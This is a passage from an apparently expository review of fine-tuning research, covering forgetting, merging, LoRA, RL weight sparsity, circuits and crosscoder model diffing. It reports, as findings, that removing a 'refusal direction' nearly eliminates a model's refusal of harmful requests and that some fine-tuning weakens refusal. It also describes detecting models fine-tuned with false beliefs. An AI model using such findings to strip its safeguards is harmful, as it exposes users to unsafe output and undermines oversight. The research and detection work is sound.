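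The starting point matters even more for measuring how much *pretraining* survives. All seven models had been through post-training before the experiment. A base model has no settled habit of refusing unsafe requests or answering in bullet points, so these models must have learned to do so from earlier fine-tuning. When legal training weakens those habits, it is mostly undoing that earlier fine-tuning.

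Losses in mathematics, code and languages are more likely to involve what the models learned in pretraining, although developers usually train these abilities further in post-training. Multilingual ability suffered most. CapTrack tests it with mathematics problems in ten languages and questions about texts in six. Llama's scores fell by as much as 29.4% after SFT and by about 9% even after DPO, while Gemma was largely unaffected. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model also lost much of its stability across languages after legal training. Its exam score held up, so testing only the exam would have missed this loss.

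### Do larger models forget less?

In most of their comparisons, Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forget less, contrary to what the 2023 result suggested. After instruction tuning, forgetting was 8.5% in the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and 6.7% in the one with 32 billion. The gap is wider as a share of the answers each model had really known before tuning, with the smaller model losing about 17% and the larger one about 9%. For the Qwen2.5-Coder models of the same sizes, the shares were 27% and 12%.

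Thede and colleagues, however, found no consistent effect of size. Smaller models lost more in a few areas, such as citing the right source, but not in general. This is more surprising because they measured losses relative to each model's starting score, so a 5-point drop counts as −6% for a model that started at 80 and −12.5% for one that started at 40. Larger models usually start higher, so they should have seemed to lose less even if they lost just as many points.

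The two studies probably disagree mostly because they measured different things. Harmon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning, where a larger model may have more room for both old and new learning. Many of CapTrack's tests measure habits, such as using bullet points, and there is no obvious reason why a larger model would keep these longer. Harmon and colleagues also compared four sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, whereas CapTrack grouped models from three families that respond very differently to training.

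*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) used low-rank adaptation to train eight models of different sizes on data about human behaviour. Larger models were better at keeping old abilities while learning new ones, but scores on formal planning still fell significantly in six of the eight. Scores on language tasks, which were closest to the training data, barely changed at any size. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* also reports that making the model larger doesn't eliminate the loss.

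### Merging a model with its earlier self

Developers who still have the original weights can try to recover lost abilities by merging the two models. In the simplest method, they take a weighted average of every weight:

merged weight = α × original weight + (1 − α) × fine-tuned weight

With α at 0.5, the merged model is halfway between the two. Ideally it would keep the old abilities and most of the new ones.

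Harmon and colleagues merged three 7-billion-parameter models with the models they came from, and the results were mostly poor. The merged OpenThinker3 was worse than either of the models that went into it. Depending on the proportions, the questions that the original got right and the merged model got wrong made up 26% or 33.5% of all questions, or about 41% or 49% of what the original had known. The merged model often repeated words or phrases without ever reaching an answer. Merging also made Qwen2.5-Coder worse. Merging worked modestly well only for the first OpenThinker model. Compared with the original model, a merged version forgot the answers to only 3.6% of all questions and did slightly better overall. But compared with OpenThinker, it forgot the answers to 9.4% of the mathematics questions.

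Thede and colleagues found a smoother trade-off. The more weight they gave to the original model, the less their merged models forgot, but the less they retained of their legal training. Several more elaborate ways of merging Llama 3.1 8B all had the same trade-off. Merging after SFT and then applying DPO recovered some of the legal performance but didn't remove the trade-off.

Merging may have worked more predictably here because the training was gentler. It consisted of one pass through 60,000 examples at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which probably changed the weights little. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the models in their own pairs had drifted too far apart to average well.

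### Training fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation is often recommended as a way to avoid forgetting, and sometimes it works well. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) used it to teach Qwen3-8B to write code in FORM, a computer algebra language, training weights equal to 0.5% of the model's total. MMLU fell from 76.5% to 73.9%. The drops were smaller in mathematics (about three problems out of 200) and general coding (about one out of 164).

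But the same technique did much more damage in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trained small models to plan the use of software tools. On 100 general multiple-choice questions, a Gemma model fell from 84% to 67%, losing 21 correct answers and gaining 4. A Qwen3 model fell from 75% to 46%. Reducing the rank of Gemma's added matrices from 32 to 8 saved only two correct answers, too few to show that the lower rank helped. Restricting a change to low rank evidently doesn't guarantee that it will be harmless.

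Thede and colleagues varied the rank more systematically and found the same trade-off as with merging. Higher ranks improved legal performance but also increased forgetting. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ had the same two effects at every rank they tried.

### Changing the data or the learning rate

Training on only one narrow task can reduce a model's general ability, at least if the model is small. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to output only four-digit document codes. The model's MMLU score fell from 40.2 to 33.6, erasing more than two fifths of its lead over guessing. The paper attributes the loss to the lack of general training data.

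Luo, Yang and colleagues had partial success adding general data, but Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect from changing how much of it they used. In one experiment, they replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general data from Tulu 3, an open collection of instructions and preferences. In another, they removed the general half of the legal mixture. Training on the Tulu 3 data weakened some abilities, including refusal of unsafe requests, and protected others, such as answering in a required format.

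So the law firm can't assume that adding general instruction examples to the contracts it trains on will protect the rest of the model. This may be because general examples written by people or other models also change how the model answers. Replay worked much better in experiments where the model wrote the replayed text itself and training penalised changes in its predictions.

The learning rate has a more dependable effect. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found a learning rate above which forgetting became catastrophic. Below that threshold, training with smaller batches generally gave equal or better results on the new task. A third pass through the data at a low rate improved those results slightly, but not enough to match a higher rate. A developer who stays below the threshold may therefore have to accept somewhat worse performance on the new task.

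## Does a small change in the weights mean a small change in the model?

Training only a small share of the weights protected general ability in some of those tests but not in others. Engineers often assume that a small change to the weights will preserve most of what the model learned in pretraining. Some results seem to support this, though "small" means something different in each. Training just 13 numbers can raise a model's mathematics score by 15 points, and RL seems to leave most weights unchanged.

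A model's weights are arranged in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. Adding 0.001 to every weight changes all of them, but a single number describes the change. The change also has a rank of only 1, where rank is the number of independent directions in which it can move the output. Changing just the 4,096 weights on the diagonal leaves 99.98% of the weights unchanged, but has full rank and can move the output in any direction. So a change may involve few trained numbers, have low rank or alter few weights, and any of these can be true without the others. None of them limits how large the change is.

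### How few numbers can fine-tune a model

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked for the fewest trainable numbers that would do the job. They froze the model and trained a short list of numbers, v, which a fixed random matrix P spread across all the weights:

new weights = original weights + P × v

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length of the shortest v that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%.

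For RoBERTa-Large, an older model used mainly to classify text, adjusting about 200 numbers was enough to reach the target on a task of judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. A similar task with far more training data needed about 800. These are upper estimates, because the researchers chose the directions at random and a better choice might need fewer. The target is also lenient for a yes-or-no task, where guessing gets about half the answers right.

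The same researchers then pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension of all six tasks fell throughout pretraining, and it was lower for easier tasks. Among existing models, larger ones generally had lower intrinsic dimensions. They interpreted intrinsic dimension as the length of the shortest description of a task for someone who already has the model. This was an early form of the program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues later measured.

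This is good evidence that most of the fine-tuned model's ability comes from pretraining. But P spreads each trained number over the whole model, so training those 200 numbers changed nearly all of its several hundred million weights.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the rank of the change. It freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B:

new matrix = W + γ × A × B

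If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, then A is 4,096 by 8 and B is 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the 16.8 million in W. One of the two starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. The fixed factor γ scales the update.

Each unit of rank gives the update one input direction and one output direction, so a rank-8 update has eight such pairs. For each pair, the update moves the output along the output direction in proportion to how far the input points along the input direction. A × B has the same 4,096 by 4,096 shape as W, so LoRA normally changes every weight in W even though it trains so few numbers.

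### Thirteen numbers and a mathematics test

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method they call TinyLoRA. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a list of paired input and output directions (singular vectors), each with a strength (its singular value). TinyLoRA takes the two strongest pairs in each matrix and trains a few numbers that control how to recombine them:

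new matrix = W + U × Σ × (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) × Vᵀ

U and V hold the directions, Σ holds their strengths, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the v's, and many weight matrices can share the same v's.

With 13 such numbers (26 bytes), RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and with 120 numbers it raised it to 95%. SFT reached only 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT does worse because it has to fit every token of the example answers, including details that don't matter, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer.

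The starting score of 76% is important because the model could already solve most of the problems. That score may be too low. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems, they compared it with a score of 88.2% on GSM8K before their training, taken from another group's tests.

| Numbers trained with RL | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
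| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

The two starting scores for one model differ by 12 points, which suggests that the prompt or the marking affects the score a great deal. Some of the 15-point gain on GSM8K may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected way. The results on the harder tests are more impressive, since training 13 numbers gave, on average, about two thirds of the improvement from training the whole model.

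Nobody could fit a method for competition mathematics into 26 bytes, so the model must have had nearly all of it already. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training changed only the style, perhaps by making the answers longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and improved very little with fewer than five. Qwen may have needed fewer because its pretraining included similar problems.

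All of these tests were in mathematics. They don't show what the 13 numbers did to the model's chemistry or its French.

### The weights that RL leaves alone

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after RL, weight by weight. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By that standard, RL, which they defined broadly to include preference methods such as DPO, changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while SFT changed 85% to 94%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 86% of its weights unchanged even after more than 8,000 steps of RL.

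When the researchers went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that RL had changed, they got almost the same model, with slightly better scores, so training the other weights seemed unnecessary. But the changes were spread over nearly every matrix, and their average rank was more than 99% of the maximum. RL's changes therefore resembled the diagonal change in the first example, which alters few weights but can move the output in almost any direction.

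Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers the model had written itself left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers also reduces forgetting. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL may preserve earlier abilities better because it changes fewer weights, but familiar data could reduce both the number of changed weights and the forgetting, without one causing the other.

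### Rounding

Much of this sparsity comes from the way computers store the weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain it for bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most models use. This format has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight disappears in rounding:

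smallest visible change ≈ weight ÷ 256

A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. A typical RL step moves it by about 0.000003, so this would take about 26 steps in the same direction.

During RL on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored values stayed the same because rounding erased nearly all the updates.

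That figure is for one step, and a full run has hundreds or thousands. Training programs usually keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps add up, and round it only when the model computes its output. But if the steps vary randomly in direction, 1,000 of them would move our weight of 0.02 by only about √1,000 ≈ 32 step lengths, or 0.0001, which is barely enough to change its rounded value. A run of a few hundred steps could therefore move nearly every weight and leave most of the rounded values unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a direct test by Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained entirely in 32-bit precision and found that the sparsity disappeared.

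A model that runs in bfloat16 uses the rounded weights, so a change that rounding removes has no effect on its answers. But if the sparsity can disappear in a finer number format, it is poor evidence that RL selectively changes a few weights and preserves the rest.

### Where the visible changes fall

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but argue that it also reveals something about RL. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 misses real changes to very small weights, so they counted any change in the stored value. By that count, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. The choice of rule matters a lot. For DeepScaleR, a small model trained with RL on mathematics, they found 53.8% unchanged, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found 77.4% with the fixed tolerance.

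Zhu and colleagues then compared five models trained with RL from the same starting model, but with different data and algorithms. Of the weights in one layer that had changed in at least one of two models, 55% to 60% had changed in both, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns. These stripes appeared early in training and grew denser. Since the training program adds up small steps in 32-bit precision, the researchers argue that rounding alone cannot explain this pattern, and that RL must keep pushing some regions of the matrix more consistently than others.

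Some of the overlap could still come from rounding. A small update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight, so the same small weights would tend to change in every run. The researchers also compared whole matrices, which is less open to this objection. SFT noticeably rotated the strongest singular directions of the pretrained matrices, while RL mostly left them in place and made its changes through weaker ones. RL trained badly when limited to the weights most important to the strong directions, but closely followed ordinary RL when limited to small weights outside those directions.

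If the strongest directions carry much of what a model learned in pretraining, this could help explain why RL tends to cause less forgetting. It is a better explanation than the number of changed weights. But the experiments measured the shape of the matrices, and no one has shown that particular facts or skills depend on those directions.

Adding one sparse change to another can also disrupt both, even if each works well alone. Wu and colleagues merged pairs of 7-billion-parameter models that had been trained separately from a common starting point. Merging two SFT models improved their results on GSM8K, but merging two RL models, whose changes were sparse, lowered them with every standard method the researchers tried. The RL models' changes pointed in almost unrelated directions. This is compatible with the overlap Zhu and colleagues found, because two runs can change the same weights in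 different ways.

### Does low-rank training forget less?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether a small change protects old abilities. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of plain text or a smaller set of instructions and answers. They measured old abilities as the average score on three tests of common sense and elementary science. The table compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

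| Training data | New skill: LoRA | New skill: full | Old abilities: LoRA | Old abilities: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, plain text | 22.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Code, instructions | 49.8 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| Mathematics, plain text | 20.3 | 29.3 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 55.9 |

(The LoRA models have rank 256, except that the score of 50.9 is for rank 64. The scores for new skills are the best that each method reached, and those for old abilities often come from a different point in training.)

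LoRA protected old abilities well when the models learned code, but made almost no difference when they learned mathematics. It also learned much less than full fine-tuning when trained on plain text. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA, so LoRA's low rank may have restricted it.

The researchers point out that a model that changes less trivially forgets less. The important comparison is how much each method forgets when both have learned the new skill equally well. With code instructions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the new skill and forgot less, but with mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

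In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that Biderman and colleagues' comparison was unfair to full fine-tuning because it used, for each method, the learning rate that taught the new skill best. Liu, Wang and Zhang tried many learning rates and saved models at several points in each run. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the best learning rate for the new skill, they reproduced the earlier result. Lowering the learning rate can therefore make full fine-tuning learn less and forget less too.

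Their result holds when fine-tuning uses the same training algorithm as pretraining, which was a version of Adam for Llama-2. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave better trade-offs, the opposite of what we would expect if low rank itself protected the model. But the study's only large model was fine-tuned on mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had also found full fine-tuning slightly better. The evidence on code comes from GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, so LoRA may still have an advantage for code in larger models.

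### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can also do a kind of damage that full fine-tuning rarely does. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the existing directions. LoRA often added strong new ones that resembled none of the old, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. In symbols, a direction y in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if:

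largest cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

Here the xᵢ are all the directions in the original matrix. The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles, and ε is a chosen cutoff, such as 0.5.

In a small RoBERTa model trained at several learning rates, higher rates produced more intruders, and LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at the highest rates. The number of intruders correlated closely with forgetting in this model (0.97) and less closely in Llama-2-7B (0.59). It had no clear relationship with accuracy on the new task in either model.

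Shuttleworth and colleagues then weakened only the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, cutting them to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. The intruders were therefore a cause of the forgetting, and some of the lost ability was still in the model. Palit and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the strongest direction of change from each matrix.

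Intruders also accumulate. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task, its performance on earlier tasks fell much faster than a fully fine-tuned model's did. It fell most at the lowest ranks, which are the smallest changes by that measure.

### When intruders appear

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update must be to create an intruder. They compare the strongest direction of the LoRA update with a threshold that depends only on the original matrix:

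an intruder appears when γ × σ₁(A × B) > θ

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of the update. For a square matrix, their formula for the threshold simplifies to:

1 ÷ θ = average over i of z ÷ (z² − σᵢ²)

The σᵢ are the original matrix's singular values, and z is a number slightly above the largest of them. If many of the original directions are nearly as strong as the strongest, the average is large and the threshold is low. The formula assumes that the update's direction is random relative to the original ones. Real updates created intruders at lower strengths than the formula predicts, usually 1.2 to 1.5 times lower.

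In 18 LoRA models, the formula's prediction was within a factor of two of the true threshold for 82% of the matrices. Using each model's median threshold for all its matrices would have scored 83%, but the median is known only after testing the trained model, whereas the formula requires only the original weights and the strength of the planned update. The formula was also good at predicting which matrices would have intruders.

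A training recipe that is safe for one model can harm another of about the same size. Under the same recipe at rank 256, 91% of the matrices in Mistral 7B had intruders, compared with 8% to 17% in Qwen and Llama models and none in OLMo 2. Mistral's score on a common-sense test fell from 62.6% to 53.4%. Halving the learning rate cut the share of matrices with intruders to 27% and raised the score to 59.0%, and the model did at least as well on the new task.

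In other experiments, Xie and Alanwar added artificial updates of equal size to matrices from Qwen. An update concentrated in one random direction created intruders in every matrix, while one that followed the strongest existing direction created none. An update spread over 16 random directions had to be three times as strong before intruders appeared. In another test, they strengthened a trained LoRA update either only in the matrices above their thresholds or only in those below, keeping the total change equal. In Qwen, strengthening it in the matrices above their thresholds did about 1.6 times as much damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. They report a 240-fold difference for Mistral, but only 3 of its 224 matrices seem to have been below the threshold, so the Qwen comparison is more reliable.

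The threshold also explains why full fine-tuning creates so few intruders. In Qwen and Llama models, full fine-tuning spread the change in the weights over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and the strongest was 100 to 200 times below the threshold. LoRA has to fit the new task into a few directions, so each one must be stronger. Low rank can therefore be the reason for the damage. But avoiding intruders doesn't prevent all forgetting. The fully fine-tuned code models from Biderman and colleagues had almost no intruders but still forgot more than the LoRA versions.

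As with short programs, if a very small update makes the law firm's model good at contracts, that is strong evidence that the base model could nearly do the work already, but weak evidence that the model kept its knowledge of chemistry.

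## Do the same representations and circuits still do the work?

Researchers have compared the insides of fine-tuned models and their base models to find out whether they still work the same way, since neither a wrong answer nor a small weight change shows this. Much of the early work was on BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that engineers mostly fine-tuned to classify text or find answers in it. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi, Pavlick and Tenney, 2020) was one of the first such studies. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) summarise it and several later studies in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, reporting that fine-tuning often changed mainly the upper layers, near the output, and left the representations in the lower layers largely intact. We would expect this if fine-tuning adds a wrapper near the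 output. But a representation can survive in a model that no longer uses it, so later researchers turned to circuits.

### Finding a circuit and moving it between models

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as an apple in Box F and a computer in Box Q, then ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completes the prompt with the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven objects.

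The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible with a form of activation patching. During a run on a normal prompt, they replaced what one component passes to another with the version from a scrambled prompt that had other boxes and objects. The score for that path is:

(probability of the right word after the swap − probability before) ÷ probability before

If the swap lowers the probability of "apple" from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is −0.5. The researchers first picked the heads with the most negative scores for their direct effect on the output, then the heads that fed into those, and so on. This gave 90 heads, and they dropped those that contributed less than 1%, leaving 72.

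Further swaps showed that some heads detect where the box comes in the list, others pass that position on to the end of the prompt, and the last group fetches the object in that position. Copying the position heads' output from a prompt about the third box tended to make the model name the third object in the current prompt.

To test whether fine-tuned versions of Llama still used this circuit, researchers fixed the output of every head outside it at that head's average over many prompts, so only the circuit's 72 heads could carry information about the particular prompt. Faithfulness is the model's accuracy under this restriction divided by its normal accuracy.

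| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama's 72 heads only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% at most. In Vicuna, the original circuit is almost enough by itself. In the two arithmetic models, the original heads work better than they did in Llama, but they account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained. When Prakash and colleagues searched these two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. More than half of each circuit was new, although the added heads had the same functions as the original ones.

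The researchers also copied the output of some heads from the arithmetic models into Llama while both processed the same prompt. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's performance to that of the fine-tuned models. This shows that the models encode the information in compatible ways, but not where the improvement comes from, because the copied output practically contains the answer. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. This result is more informative because Llama's own heads must still use the position to look up the object.

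The researchers treated all the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, as part of the circuit, so changes in those layers would not have lowered the faithfulness scores. They also studied only one task and three fine-tuned models, and they say it will take more tasks and models to establish whether the result is typical.

### Tasks that the base model does badly

Llama could already track objects fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose mathematical tasks, such as adding numbers or continuing a sequence, on which the base model got only 10% to 47% right. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on each task and looked for the circuit at about ten points during training.

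They described a circuit as a set of nodes (heads and feed-forward layers) and edges (the connections that carry one node's output to another). Testing every edge by patching would take too long, so they used gradients to estimate how much each edge mattered and kept the top 5%. Then they measured how fast the circuit changed:

change rate = average, over successive checkpoints, of (number of edges changed ÷ number of edges in the first circuit)

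Wang and colleagues calculated the same rate for nodes and found that edges changed two to three times as much in the three tasks they highlight. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and in two larger models. The largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, changed most. The earliest layers changed little, much as in BERT. They conclude that fine-tuning builds a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing components, rather than just adding a few heads to the old one.

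Some of the gap between edges and nodes comes from how the researchers counted changes. A head that loses six of its ten connections adds six to the count of changed edges but nothing to the count of changed nodes, because it is still in the circuit. An edge that drops out and later returns counts twice, and a tiny change in importance can move an edge across the 5% cutoff. The researchers checked that the circuits stay fairly stable when they alter some of the prompts. Comparing the variation from altering prompts with the change from fine-tuning would show how much of that change is noise.

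A practical test suggests that the changes are not all noise and that the layers that changed most matter for learning the task. When the researchers gave the five layers with the most changed edges a higher rank in low-rank adaptation, the model continued 92.2% of sequences correctly, compared with 81.7% when five random layers got the higher rank.

The choice of task may explain most of the disagreement with Prakash and colleagues. A circuit counts as faithful if it reproduces what the model does, right or wrong. Before fine-tuning, Pythia correctly answered 18.3% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 300, so its circuit mostly produced wrong answers. Fine-tuning could hardly have raised accuracy to about 80% without changing that circuit a good deal. Llama, by contrast, already had a working method for tracking boxes, which fine-tuning could improve.

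The two studies also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues tested the tasks they had trained the model on, while the arithmetic models in the Llama study were never trained on the box task. Prakash and colleagues also compared sets of heads rather than the full set of connections. A circuit that grows from 72 heads to 175 must gain many new connections, so counting connections might have suggested a new circuit in their models too.

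A model may reuse old parts even for a task that is almost entirely new to it. Before fine-tuning, Pythia solved only 0.9% of two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. Wang and colleagues merged its circuits for the two separate steps and compared the result with the circuit for the two-step problems. The two shared 470 of their 1,000 strongest connections. By comparison, the circuits for addition and multiplication shared 357, so the extra overlap is modest.

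For the law firm, this suggests that fine-tuning would probably extend the existing circuits for tasks the base model did well, such as finding the parties to a contract, and do more rewiring for a form of argument the base model could barely produce.

### Facts, truth, refusal and confidence

General post-training could affect a model's knowledge differently from its behaviour. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their SFT-only versions and their fully post-trained "Instruct" versions. Most of its detailed figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

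They located facts using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", asking the model whether each was true. While the model read the false statement, they replaced its internal representation at one layer and token with the corresponding one from the true statement. If the answer moved towards "TRUE", they took that layer and token to be a place where the model stores or retrieves the fact. They repeated this for every layer and token to map these places in each model.

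The maps of the base model and its descendants were almost the same, with correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 over seven sets of statements, one of which contained facts from the post-training data. The correlations probably exaggerate the similarity, though. The researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the maps agree automatically wherever both models show little effect. The strong effects were at the city, the country and the last token, which almost any model would have to use to judge such a sentence. Comparing these maps with one from an unrelated model would have shown how high the correlation can get without common training.

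Representations of facts from the base model nearly always worked when patched into the post-trained model, but patching in the other direction often failed. The post-trained model could therefore still use the old representations, and it had also developed some that the base model couldn't use.

Du and colleagues then looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. A probe built from the base model's direction worked about as well on the post-trained models as their own probes did, scoring between 2.3 points worse and 3.8 points better. Adding the base model's direction to a post-trained model's activations also flipped its answers as effectively as adding the post-trained model's own direction.

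Refusal was different. The researchers found each model's refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. The table shows the effects of removing each direction from the Instruct model or adding it. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it began with words such as "I can't".

| Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
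|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged model) | 98% | 0% |
| The Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| The SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, but the SFT model refused 85% of harmless requests after the researchers added it. Earlier work that Du and colleagues cite found that the Instruct model's direction can make a base model refuse. The base model's later layers must therefore already be able to turn such a signal into a refusal, and post-training seems to have changed what produces the signal.

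To study confidence, they examined "entropy neurons", which make a model more or less sure of its next token without changing which token it ranks first. Base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so something else must cause the difference in confidence between them.

### Features that only the chat model seems to have

Researchers who study one circuit at a time have to decide in advance what to look for. Model diffing instead searches for whatever differs between two models. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. It learns a large dictionary of features, each meant to stand for one concept, and describes the activations of both models with it:

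activation ≈ constant + sum over features of (strength × direction)

For any piece of text, each feature has the same strength in both models but a separate direction in each. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret. If a feature's direction has a length near zero in the base model, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers called a feature "chat-only" if its direction was less than a fifth as long in the base model as in the chat model.

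Minder and colleagues found that this count was much too high. The original crosscoder's training penalizes the length of every direction. If a concept contributes only a little to the base model's activations, training can lower the total loss by shrinking that direction to zero, even though the base model represents the concept. The crosscoder may also describe a concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model. The first feature then looks chat-only, although both models represent the concept.

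The original crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features when comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, researchers calculated how much of its chat-model direction best fitted the base model's activations. This amount should be close to zero if the base model lacks the feature, but most of the features failed this test. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features active, instead of using a length penalty, largely avoided the problem.

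Minder and colleagues also checked whether the remaining features affect behaviour. They added chat-specific features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's later layers. Adding the half that the new crosscoder ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model near the start of a response, while adding the other half closed 6%. The chat-specific features respond to things like harmful requests, false claims by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

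About 40% of the chat-only features were active mostly on the special tokens that mark where a user's message or the model's reply begins and ends. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the features. So a good part of what makes the model an assistant depends on a few positions in the text. This fits the view that fine-tuning mainly changes which of its abilities a model uses.

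The crosscoder can't confirm that view, however, because it can't show whether chat training created an ability or selected an existing one. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a feature learned in chat training from an old one that now responds to different text. Over whole responses, the activity that the crosscoder did not capture also mattered at least as much as the activity it did.

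### Models fine-tuned on one narrow subject

Crosscoders have the opposite problem when the fine-tuning is narrow. The differences are then so small and rare that the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features on what the models have in common and misses the new behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, corrected for this by reserving 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. They also trained the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations directly:

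predicted difference = sum over the reserved features of strength × (direction in the fine-tuned model − direction in the base)

Part of the training text consisted of responses that the two models had written to general prompts, which made their differences easier to detect.

The researchers tried this on ten models that others had fine-tuned to have one odd trait, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. In all ten, they found at least one feature that changed the relevant behaviour when they strengthened or weakened it. The best earlier crosscoder revealed such a feature in six of the models. When they compared a model with an identical copy, no feature stood out, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

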